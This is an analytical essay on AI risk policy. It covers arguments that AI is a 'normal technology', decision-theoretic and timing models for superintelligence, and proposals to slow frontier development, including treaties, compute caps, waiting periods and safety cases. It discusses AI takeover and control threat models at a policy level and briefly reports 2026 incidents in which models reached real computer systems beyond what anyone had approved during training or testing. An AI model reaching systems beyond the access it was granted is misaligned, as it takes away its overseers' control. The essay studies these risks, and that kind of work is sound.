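"AI as Normal Technology" bases its argument on the differences between invention, application and diffusion. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Application turns a method into a product. Diffusion happens as people and organisations adopt the product and change how they work. AI companies have sped up invention, but application and diffusion have their own speed limits. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until they redesigned whole factories around it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults were using generative AI,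 but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

AI also spreads more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A sepsis-detection tool built by the company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the diagnosis in testing but was no help with new patients. An AI can learn chess in hours by playing itself because losing a game does no harm, whereas self-driving cars, whose mistakes can kill people, have taken more than two decades.

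Narayanan and Kapoor think that most of AI's benefits and harms come from its use, so the speed of invention matters less than people fear. They also doubt that AI will far outperform people who use AI, except in a few areas like chess. They predict, for example, that it won't do much better than trained teams at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think companies can control such systems with audits, monitoring, limited access and automatic shut-offs, even if alignment remains unsolved.

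They therefore want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. For example, they would counter AI-written scam emails by improving spam filters and browsers, since a model has no information about whether a persuasive email is for marketing or fraud. They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can have powerful AI. Nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, but if AI is a normal technology, it would make a few companies more powerful and leave everyone else dependent on them.

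*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) keeps to this view. It argues that a sudden breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt the view, which predicts slow effects even from rapid progress. So the mathematical results of 2026 don't refute it. The economic evidence so far supports it. AI hasn't yet had large effects on GDP or employment, and even Amodei thinks businesses get only 5–10% of the value that existing models could give them.

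In his July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless/until there's a discontinuity". He said recursive self-improvement might cause one, but that he wasn't very worried about it. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, includes one from August whose title says AI agents "can't yet do open-ended AI research", based on two case studies. METR's finding that AI has probably caused most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research doesn't contradict this, because a tool can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them.

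The argument that AI will diffuse slowly has a gap, because an AI company can put a new model to work on its own research within days, without redesigning a factory or waiting for a medical regulator. Diffusion is almost instant in the one industry where it could speed up invention itself. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including slow diffusion, strict speed limits on progress and the idea that control is enough without alignment.

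An AI may also do harm before anyone adopts it. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips quickly and tries to steal them. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. The incidents of 2026 only partly fit this example. The damage was small and the companies did make changes, but the models had reached real computer systems during training or testing without anyone having decided to trust them with that access, in some cases because of simple set-up mistakes.

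*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, concedes that a human attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The same would be true of an AI acting against its developers' wishes. Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) agreed with the two researchers about jobs but not about safety, because new abilities can surprise even a model's developers. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, so it can't reassure anyone whose main worry is an arms race.

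### Does talk of superintelligence serve the companies?

Other critics think the debate itself does harm. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema, James O'Sullivan (2025) argues that warnings of extinction make AI executives look like humanity's reluctant guardians. He says the warnings also help to justify huge investments and concentrated power, and draw attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose every movement is directed by an algorithm. He notes that people have been promising human-level AI in "a couple of decades" since the mid-twentieth century, a timeline short enough to attract money now while still putting off accountability.

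O'Sullivan's best evidence is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when talk of saving humanity had little influence once it threatened a large investment. The board tried to dismiss Altman over concerns about his candour, but staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned while board members resigned.

Someone can agree with some of this and still think AI is important. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that fears of malicious superintelligence have drawn attention away from the political and economic dangers, but also that AI's effects could be unlike those of earlier automation. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, is suspicious of the excitement about AGI partly because people define the term in so many ways.

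An executive's motives are a good reason to check a warning, but they don't make it false. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has an equally obvious financial reason to tell people not to worry. Hinton also warns of extinction, and he has no company to promote. O'Sullivan says the story of superintelligence helps companies avoid regulation, but Amodei now wants the government to be able to block Anthropic's models. Such rules could still suit Anthropic if smaller companies found them harder to meet.

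The evidence that superintelligence has crowded out other concerns is also weak. Candidates who campaigned on AI in the 2026 midterms talked about everyday problems, and California's new workplace laws address the kind of harms O'Sullivan describes. Spending on AI safety is tiny compared with spending on building AI, so if work on present harms is underfunded, safety research is unlikely to be the main reason.

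### Waiting for evidence

A government that regulates early has to guess what a technology will do. If it waits until it knows, people and businesses may depend on the technology so heavily that changing it is very expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. *Could AI drive transformative social progress?* calls it a structural problem in managing technology's effects on society.

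People who favour waiting warn against regulating on the basis of guesses. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations relaxed the rules, and encryption made online banking and shopping possible. Strict early rules might have prevented much of this online commerce.

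Waiting to regulate a technology can save money if the government learns more about the danger in the meantime. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion, and a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case it will do $100 billion of damage without the rule. If the government acts now, it pays $10 billion. If it waits a year and learns whether the technology is dangerous, it needs the rule only one time in five, so it pays $2 billion on average. Waiting therefore saves $8 billion on average, as long as the technology does no harm during that year.

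But the harm might happen during the year of waiting. With these numbers, waiting is still better unless a dangerous technology would have at least a 44% chance of doing its damage in that year. If the damage would be $1 trillion, that threshold falls to 4%. For extinction it would be far lower still, and nobody would survive to apply what was learned. Waiting also assumes that the government can act as soon as it learns the truth. If a regulator needs 18 months to start work, a warning one year before the disaster comes too late.

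Waiting for evidence can also mean delaying the launch of an AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models a developer who has a system ready but doesn't know whether its chance of causing a catastrophe is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. The developer tests the system each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to the remaining risk. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to keep working on safety if it keeps failing. The tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, but they help identify very dangerous systems. People who want more evidence before regulating AI should therefore explain why companies don't also need more evidence before building it.

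### Choosing without probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor object that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. If they are right, AI risk is a case of what economists call Knightian or deep uncertainty, where people can list the possible outcomes but can't put probabilities on them. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* suggests that AI may raise such problems for regulators.

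Economists have developed ways to choose without probabilities. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain three criteria, including one that does use probabilities. Their own subject is whether AI could beat people at drawing conclusions from incomplete data, and they doubt that present methods will. But the same criteria can help with decisions about building AI. In this invented example, a disaster is as bad as a success is good:

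| | Result if AI is safe | Result if AI is dangerous | Average, at a 10% chance of danger | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 100 | −100 | 80 | 100 |
| Go slowly | 70 | −40 | 59 | 40 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Someone who trusts the 10% figure and wants the best average result should go ahead. Stopping is best under the maximin criterion, which compares only the worst results. The minimax-regret criterion compares how far each choice could fall short of the best choice for the same situation. Going slowly falls short by 30 points if AI is safe and 40 if it is dangerous, while either of the other choices could fall short by 100, so going slowly is best under this criterion.

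Without the 10% figure, the case for going ahead at full speed is weaker in this example. Other numbers could give other answers, and Dominitz and Manski say that decision theory can't show that any one criterion is more intelligent than the others. They are more concerned that people start with a realistic list of what might happen. They criticise both ignoring credible evidence and the opposite mistake of "incredible certitude", meaning strong belief without a credible basis. Someone who is certain of doom and someone who is certain that AI will stay under control may both be making this second mistake.

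Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because more research might show that the risk is zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers thought had a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out an impact. The comparison is fair, but the astronomers had seven years and could watch the asteroid without bringing it closer, whereas researchers learn about dangerous AI partly by building more capable AI.

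### How many lives would delay cost?

About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might be able to save most of them. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only people alive today and begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. A person can expect to live longer with a launch if

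(1 − p) × L₁ > L₀

Here p is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, L₀ is the number of years the person can expect to live without it, and L₁ is the number they can expect if it goes well. Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, roughly global life expectancy minus a typical person's age. He sets L₁ at 1,400 years, the average lifespan if people kept a healthy 20-year-old's yearly risk of death forever. Launching is then worthwhile for any p below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

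If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before it, the limit falls from 97% to 44%. At that discount rate, 40 expected years are worth about 18 of today's years, and 1,400 are worth only about 33, because most of the extra centuries are far away. If life with superintelligence would also be twice as good, the limit rises to 72%.

A person could also wait for safety research to lower the risk. In Bostrom's formula without discounting, the best delay in years is

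t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p₀ is the risk today and r measures how fast it falls. The yearly chance of death is m₀ without superintelligence (1 in 40) and m₁ with it (1 in 1,400). If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The formula gives these results:

| Risk today | Risk falls by 1% of itself each year | By 10% | By 50% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
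| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is usually pointless if safety progress is very slow, and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. Under the model, people should also stop waiting while the risk is still high. If the risk falls by 10% a year, they should stop once it reaches 19%, because the deaths from another year's delay would then outweigh the gain in safety. A 3% discount rate raises the best delay for a 20% risk from eight months to 2.6 years.

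The answer also depends on age. Someone with 10 years left to live should accept a 20% risk immediately, even if it is falling by 10% a year, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait four years. Bostrom adds that poor and sick people have less to lose and more to gain, so policies that give them priority would favour an earlier launch.

He leaves out everyone who hasn't been born yet. Suppose that, unless superintelligence destroys humanity, ten future people will exist for each person alive today, each living for 1,400 years. If their lives count equally, the best delay for a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year rises from eight months to nearly 28 years. By then the risk would have dropped to about 1%, but half of the people alive today would have died. The best delay would be shorter if something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. Binder's *A simple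 model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) takes such dangers into account and finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

In an online preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that a full answer would have to include other important factors. One reply in the online discussion of the paper correctly notes that governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and care relatively little even about foreigners, but this doesn't justify how governments behave. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper's support for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, so he would probably gain more than most people from an early launch that went well.

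Medical advances made without superintelligence would also weaken the case for hurrying. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. Most people could then expect to be alive in 50 years, so it might make sense to wait that long for much safer AI. He doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is.

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until AGI exists and then, in many cases, pause for some months or a few years before fully deploying it, because researchers can learn most from the actual system. The world has so far followed the first half of this advice. If Huang is right that AGI has arrived, the pause should begin about now, but the closest example is Anthropic's six-week delay. Bostrom would prefer that the leading company pause by using up its own lead, and he notes that such leads are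 only a few months long.

### Trial and error, and the danger of central control

Most technologies improved because many people tried different things and copied what worked. A central planner would have lacked the necessary knowledge, much of which workers learn on the job and never write down. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and open about safety, and it now leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Regulators set standards and could take licences away, but they didn't choose the technology.

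Heavy regulation could end this competition. A licence that costs millions of dollars is a minor expense for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, only their staff can study them closely, and a flaw in one model can affect every product built on it. Similarly, computer worms spread around the world in the 2000s partly because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

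Enforcement could also keep expanding. As training gets cheaper, officials would have to watch smaller and smaller projects, restrict models that anyone can download, and perhaps control what researchers publish. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could go wrong. It might exempt the military and push AI research into secret programmes, require a powerful surveillance system, or turn into an unintended permanent ban. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance dangerously fast when it ended.

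In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The export letter to Anthropic that June arguably did all three. The letter supports their fear of arbitrary power, but officials might have had less reason to improvise if Congress had already passed a law with clear standards and a right of appeal.

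Trial and error works when people survive their mistakes and those responsible bear the consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list industries, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, in which competition made products or workplaces more dangerous until governments stepped in. A failed self-driving company can go bankrupt and leave its rivals to learn from it, but after an AI takeover there might be nobody left to learn. A free market would not necessarily keep power spread out either, since a few companies already lead the field and the first to build superintelligence might dominate the rest.

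Rules can also spare small companies. California's SB 53 covers only developers of frontier models, and it imposes some duties, such as publishing a safety framework, only on the large ones. Amodei's proposed tests would also exempt smaller models. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, offers another compromise in the interview *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal* (2025). He takes seriously the possibility that superintelligence is coming soon, but prefers measures that would be worthwhile even if it isn't. Many of these measures would also make today's products more reliable.

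Few of these writers defend what governments are doing. Narayanan and Kapoor want public money and expertise to protect schools, hospitals and power grids from AI-assisted attacks. They also complain that the US government hasn't acted even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for independent safety researchers. If they are right about AI, it was reasonable not to ban powerful models, but neglecting hospital security was still a mistake.

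### Facts and values

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements, at least in principle:

| Disagreement about facts | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Will AI make AI research much faster? | Outside measurements of progress inside several companies |
| Can AI do serious harm before anyone deploys it? | Full records of incidents and near-misses during training and testing |
| How much safer would an extra year make AI? | The same safety tests on successive models |
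| Do safety rules protect large companies from competition? | A comparison of new companies' success under strict and loose rules |

Companies hold much of this evidence, so waiting for it to appear by itself makes little sense.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. Two people could agree that the risk is 20% and falling by 10% a year, yet one might want to launch in eight months and the other in nearly 28 years, because only the second counts future people. Experiments cannot show whether a year of life in the distant future matters as much as one now, or how much danger the young should face so that the old can live longer.

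People also disagree about who may impose risks and restrictions on others. Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. This is a good reason to be careful about banning AI research over a danger that many experts doubt. But companies are also exposing the public to a risk based on the controversial belief that they can keep superintelligence under control. Unlike Bostrom's patient, who can refuse the operation, someone who would rather keep 40 ordinary years than gamble them for 1,400 has no choice once a company decides to launch.

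## What would a better response look like?

People who disagree about how much risk to accept can still agree on some of what a good policy should do. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) look for this common ground by asking how the approach of superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever those are now, rather than by working out what one ethical theory implies. One voter may care a lot about economic equality and another very little. But if superintelligence could make a few owners vastly richer than everyone else, both might have reason to care more than they do today, and a policy that shared the gains would be an improvement by either's standards. They call this a "vector field" approach, after diagrams in which an arrow at each point shows which way to move from there.

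The criteria come under four headings:

- Efficiency is about the size of the total benefit. A good policy puts a lot of skilled effort into safety, prevents dangerous races and limits upheaval. It also lets people realise the technology's full potential eventually, and soon enough for people alive today to enjoy some of it.
- Allocation is about who benefits. Superintelligence would put everyone at risk, so everyone should get a share of the gains.
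- Population is about new minds. Companies could copy a digital mind millions of times, so a good policy covers how many such minds people create and how they treat them.
- Process is about how people decide. They need technical understanding, and they need to be able to act quickly and change course.

These criteria can conflict. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that if global coordination might fail catastrophically, it could make sense to favour a path that gives one actor enough power to stabilise the world. Few people who want power widely shared would like that path. The criteria also can't settle how long to delay superintelligence, because how much someone prefers earlier benefits to eventual ones depends on their values. The criteria are more useful for finding gaps. For example, Amodei's five principles for legislation all concern safety and speed, and none covers sharing AI's gains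 or protecting digital minds, although he has proposed taxes and income support elsewhere.

### Four designs

Amodei's proposal of 30 November would need only an American law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and embedded evaluators would check that safeguards work as the company describes. The law would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. Lifland quotes Amodei as favouring rules that block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

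The government could stop a company from selling a dangerous model or using it internally, under a procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further than the federal rules in most areas, and that obeying those rules shouldn't protect a careless company from lawsuits.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July, is much more ambitious. It describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, lists its principles:

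- Buy time by banning rapid, automated self-improvement.
- Publish the research done in frontier training data centres, while data centres that serve customers stay private.
- Let several companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability.
- Make progress reversible by giving each country kill switches for computing equipment that the other builds after the deal.

*Total research transparency would be nice* calls publishing research the "beating heart" of the plan. Publication would let outsiders spot dangerous methods and make cheating easier to notice. It would also remove much of the reward for racing, since a company couldn't keep a discovery to itself.

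The kill switches address a danger that the slowdown creates. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* compares the computing power that an agreement takes away from AI research to dry tinder, because both countries could put all of it into a very fast race if the deal collapsed. Destroying the equipment would prevent this, but a false alarm could destroy a great deal of computing power that businesses in both countries had come to depend on.

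Plan A also restricts manufacturing. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a critique on LessWrong, each country's production of robots and computing could grow no more than fourfold a year, and in 2032 a permit for one robot would cost around $200,000. Computing already grows roughly fourfold a year, so most of the slowdown would have to come from the limits on research. According to the critique, the robot cap would slow economic growth significantly, and the two caps would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. The United States, for instance, would object to caps based on how many robots each country already had.

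If China refused any deal, the project would turn to Plan B, in which the United States would go as slowly as its lead allowed and try to slow China down. Westover (2026) calls slowing China down sabotage in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. Preparing for Plan B could spoil Plan A, because Chinese officials won't easily trust a government they catch planning to sabotage their data centres.

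In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose a treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the operations used to train DeepSeek's R1 model. People could keep using existing models.

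Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, which is about the most an H100 can achieve in training, 16 of them would take a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. A small group could therefore evade the approval rule quite easily, but breaking the ban would take much longer.

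Limits on computing power wouldn't work for long by themselves, because algorithms keep improving, sometimes suddenly after a single discovery. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought as much progress as about two years of ordinary improvement. They would therefore ban research towards more capable general AI, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They think governments could enforce the ban with interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers, because at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

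The United States and China would run the treaty through a joint council, which other powers could be allowed to join. They might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had built up a years-long record of success and experts agreed that their methods worked. Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would have serious drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of better AI, companies and investors would lose money, inspections could leak secrets, and the United States would give up its lead.

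One of their assumptions may already have failed. They wanted to stop before anyone trained an AI that could do much of the work of AI research, because once such an AI existed, governments would have to police the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. A year later, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic says it has met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. A treaty signed now would probably need more intrusive inspections than the one they drafted.

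Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes allowing most forms of powerful AI and forbidding only AGI, which it defines as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A company could still make a highly intelligent drug-design program, or a general assistant that acts only with a person's approval. Regulation would be stricter for systems with more of the three properties, and developers of systems with all three would be liable for harm even if they had been careful. As a backstop, Aguirre would cap training at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty, and limit the speed at which a system runs.

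This design is weak because autonomy is easy to add. A programmer can make a general model act on its own by writing a short program that keeps sending it new instructions. Companies now sell agents that work alone for hours on many kinds of task, so enforcing Aguirre's rules might mean taking products away from people who already use them.

| Design | What triggers action | Who decides | Main costs | What it assumes | How it could fail |
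|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | A new frontier model, or one that crosses a danger threshold | US agencies and licensed testers | Slower research and releases | Good choices can make the risk very small | Testers miss a danger, or China catches up |
| Plan A | A US–China deal | Both governments | Trade secrets, growth, and later benefits | Both governments choose well for years | A secret project, or a race after the deal collapses |
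| Plan B | China refuses a deal | The US government | Conflict with China | The US can stay ahead while going slowly | Sabotage leads to war |
| Treaty to halt progress | Training above the limit, or banned research | A US–China council | Decades without better general AI | Almost every country joins or gives way | New methods need little computing |
| Aguirre's limits | Three properties together, or too much computing | Regulators and courts | Fully autonomous general AI | Regulators can measure the properties | Users turn permitted tools into forbidden ones |

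### Tools for slowing down

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) says that safe development depends on progress in safety research, good risk assessments, and the ability to hold back capabilities when necessary. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. Some ways of holding back capabilities rely more on good risk assessments than others. A rule that stops a company when its model looks dangerous is only as reliable as the test for danger, while a waiting period works even if nobody can measure the risk.

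During a waiting period like the one Anthropic is trying, a company may test a new model and perhaps sell it, but its researchers must keep using older models to build more capable ones. Amodei suggests that a legally required waiting period start at 60 to 90 days, and that an agency be able to lengthen it substantially.

Lifland estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is longer partly because more models would have to go through a wait before that point. Lifland stresses that both figures are medians of wide ranges. They assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by improving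 its models in many small steps. Even if the estimates are right, two months is only a little over half the time METR's time horizon takes to double.

Longer waits would have larger effects. AI Futures Project suggested in July that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, and Westover suggests six months. The project adds that a wait should appeal even to people who doubt that recursive self-improvement will progress far, since a company would lose little by waiting if new models don't speed up research much. Enforcement is the hard part, because auditors would have to inspect what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research.

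A cap on computing limits the resources a company puts into making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company log and classify every job that runs on its chips, counting any job that improves capabilities as capability research even if it also improves safety. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its computing for capability research, 19% for customers and 4% for other research. A government could then require it to move most of the 64% to customers and safety.

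Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of a company's computing from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Lowering the share from 64% to 15% cuts research computing 4.3-fold. If the company's total computing grows 3.75-fold a year, as the growth rates in Google DeepMind's report imply, its research computing will return to the old level after about 13 months. A fixed percentage therefore causes only a one-time delay. To keep progress slow, a government would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the company's total computing.

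*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models a limit on total computing, in which halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of AI time horizons, so they would double every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6. But the model excludes the possibility that AI could set off runaway progress through better software alone, and preventing runaway progress is the main purpose of a slowdown.

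The AI Futures Project also proposes minimums, such as 70% of computing for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for capability research. To stop companies from passing off capability research as safety research, it would make them publish the code and results of their safety work, with some exceptions. A company that cheated would be giving its competitors a discovery it had paid for. But publication might make the safety research less useful, because a company would avoid testing its best secret methods. The project would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it if the arrangement worked. A 100% minimum for customers would amount to a pause.

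Capability thresholds tie the pace of AI development to safety evidence. When a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous, the company must make a safety case, an argument that the model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. Outside auditors must accept it before the company can continue. In principle this is the best tool, because it slows a company only when that lowers the risk, and it rewards safer methods. But the AI Futures Project's worked example shows how hard it would be to set the standard. If the chance of an AI takeover is 75% at full speed and 40% under regulation, each of three companies could run a risk of about 1% a month. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours.

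Westover thinks safety cases aren't ready to control the pace of AI development. Nobody knows how to make a convincing one for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve, and they could officially approve a dangerous model. Westover compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than the driver thinks. Thieves could also steal a company's methods before it had built anything dangerous.

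The think tank IFP proposes a compromise in which the government would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing and staff to other work, such as new applications. Officials would need to measure what AI could do, but they wouldn't need proof that it was safe. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) recommends using limits on computing, safety standards and speed limits in sequence. This makes sense because waiting periods and caps could start while researchers were still learning how to judge a safety case.

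### Is an American slowdown enough?

Amodei writes that good choices can make AI's risks "very small". The November essay says little about international agreement, so Lifland takes him to mean that a slowdown within the United States could probably achieve this, though Amodei's September plan did include coordination with China. A domestic slowdown needs only one government's consent. Amodei opposes a complete stop.

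The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about 4 to 8 months. But since Chinese companies learn so much from American models, it estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. That would cover the low end of the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment work. A slowdown might even increase the lead when it mattered most, by giving American companies time to protect their models from Chinese spies before the models became superhuman.

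Lifland wants a delay of many years and doubts that researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligence within a year or two, even with help from AI. Scher and colleagues warn that early AI systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem, and that more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. They think even a deal between the United States and China would gain only a couple of years unless it also covered other countries, because the next most advanced developer would catch up.

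A delay of many years could be hard to end. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on a wave of investment that would be difficult to restart, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter". wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Grace finds it hard to believe that people would give up something so valuable for very long, and thinks the harm from too much regulation would be tiny compared with the harm from too little. Grace is probably right that people would resume development. Even on wolajacy's account, chips would keep improving after the investors left, so a later attempt would cost less.

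People who want an international agreement can still support an American slowdown as a first step, even if they doubt it would be enough. Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would most likely not prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to arrange something more durable. The AI Futures Project adds that China might adopt similar rules on its own, and that the United States could speed up again if China didn't.

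Nobody has good evidence on how long alignment will take, which is a reason to prepare for the longer delay as well. If a year turns out to be enough, governments will have wasted some money on inspection methods and diplomacy. If it isn't, a government that spent the year only on domestic rules would have to start negotiating when its lead was nearly gone.

### Which steps are politically possible?

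The treaty is politically impossible for now. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist, and they offer a version in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures between countries. Political impossibility is a much weaker objection to several smaller steps that most of these writers support.

Better security requires little political action. Amodei, Westover and the AI Futures Project all want American companies to protect their models from theft, and a company can start doing so without a law or a treaty. Even people whose only goal is to beat China should want this.

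Incident reports and embedded evaluators also pass the test. Lifland supports both parts of Amodei's proposal, and sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor want more transparency and auditing. California already requires large developers to report serious incidents, and Anthropic has voluntarily let evaluators in. A federal law would mainly extend these practices to companies that would rather avoid them.

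Audited figures on computing would be new, but the politics look promising. Larsen and Dean point out that almost any limit on AI development needs such figures, because a company could otherwise break the rules on computers it didn't report. According to Leicht, Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move computing from research to serving customers, and David Sacks, who usually opposes regulation, has made a similar argument for putting products ahead of a potentially uncontrollable process. Politicians who dislike talk of extinction could therefore support this shift as good for business. But Leicht warns that companies could game limits on computing fairly easily.

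Giving the government power to block a dangerous model is harder, but the three main proposals in Congress would all grant it. A stronger objection is that officials might abuse the power. Lifland accepts that disputed decisions are unavoidable while risk assessment is so immature, but still prefers having the government decide to letting companies judge the risks of their own work.

A waiting period faces the strongest resistance, because it would take something valuable from the most successful companies. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could order a slowdown with little preparation. A reader replied on its blog that a new federal rule usually takes 12 to 24 months to write, and that a single judge can then suspend it. Congress could avoid much of this delay by writing a simple 60-day wait into law. The bill would still need enough votes and probably Trump's signature, so this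 step is possible but far from certain.

Governments can also practise slowing AI before they need to do it sharply. Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether to slow AI sharply today, but they all want to do so once AI has fully automated programming, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They all support trying milder limits now. They suggest a trial in which companies devote 5–20% of their computing to safety research and publish the results, and they also suggest developing ways to verify an international deal. None of these early steps requires China's consent. Leicht expects that politicians will eventually become alarmed by the speed of AI and ask for a clever way to slow it down. He thinks that if nobody has one ready, they may just shut down a lab or two.
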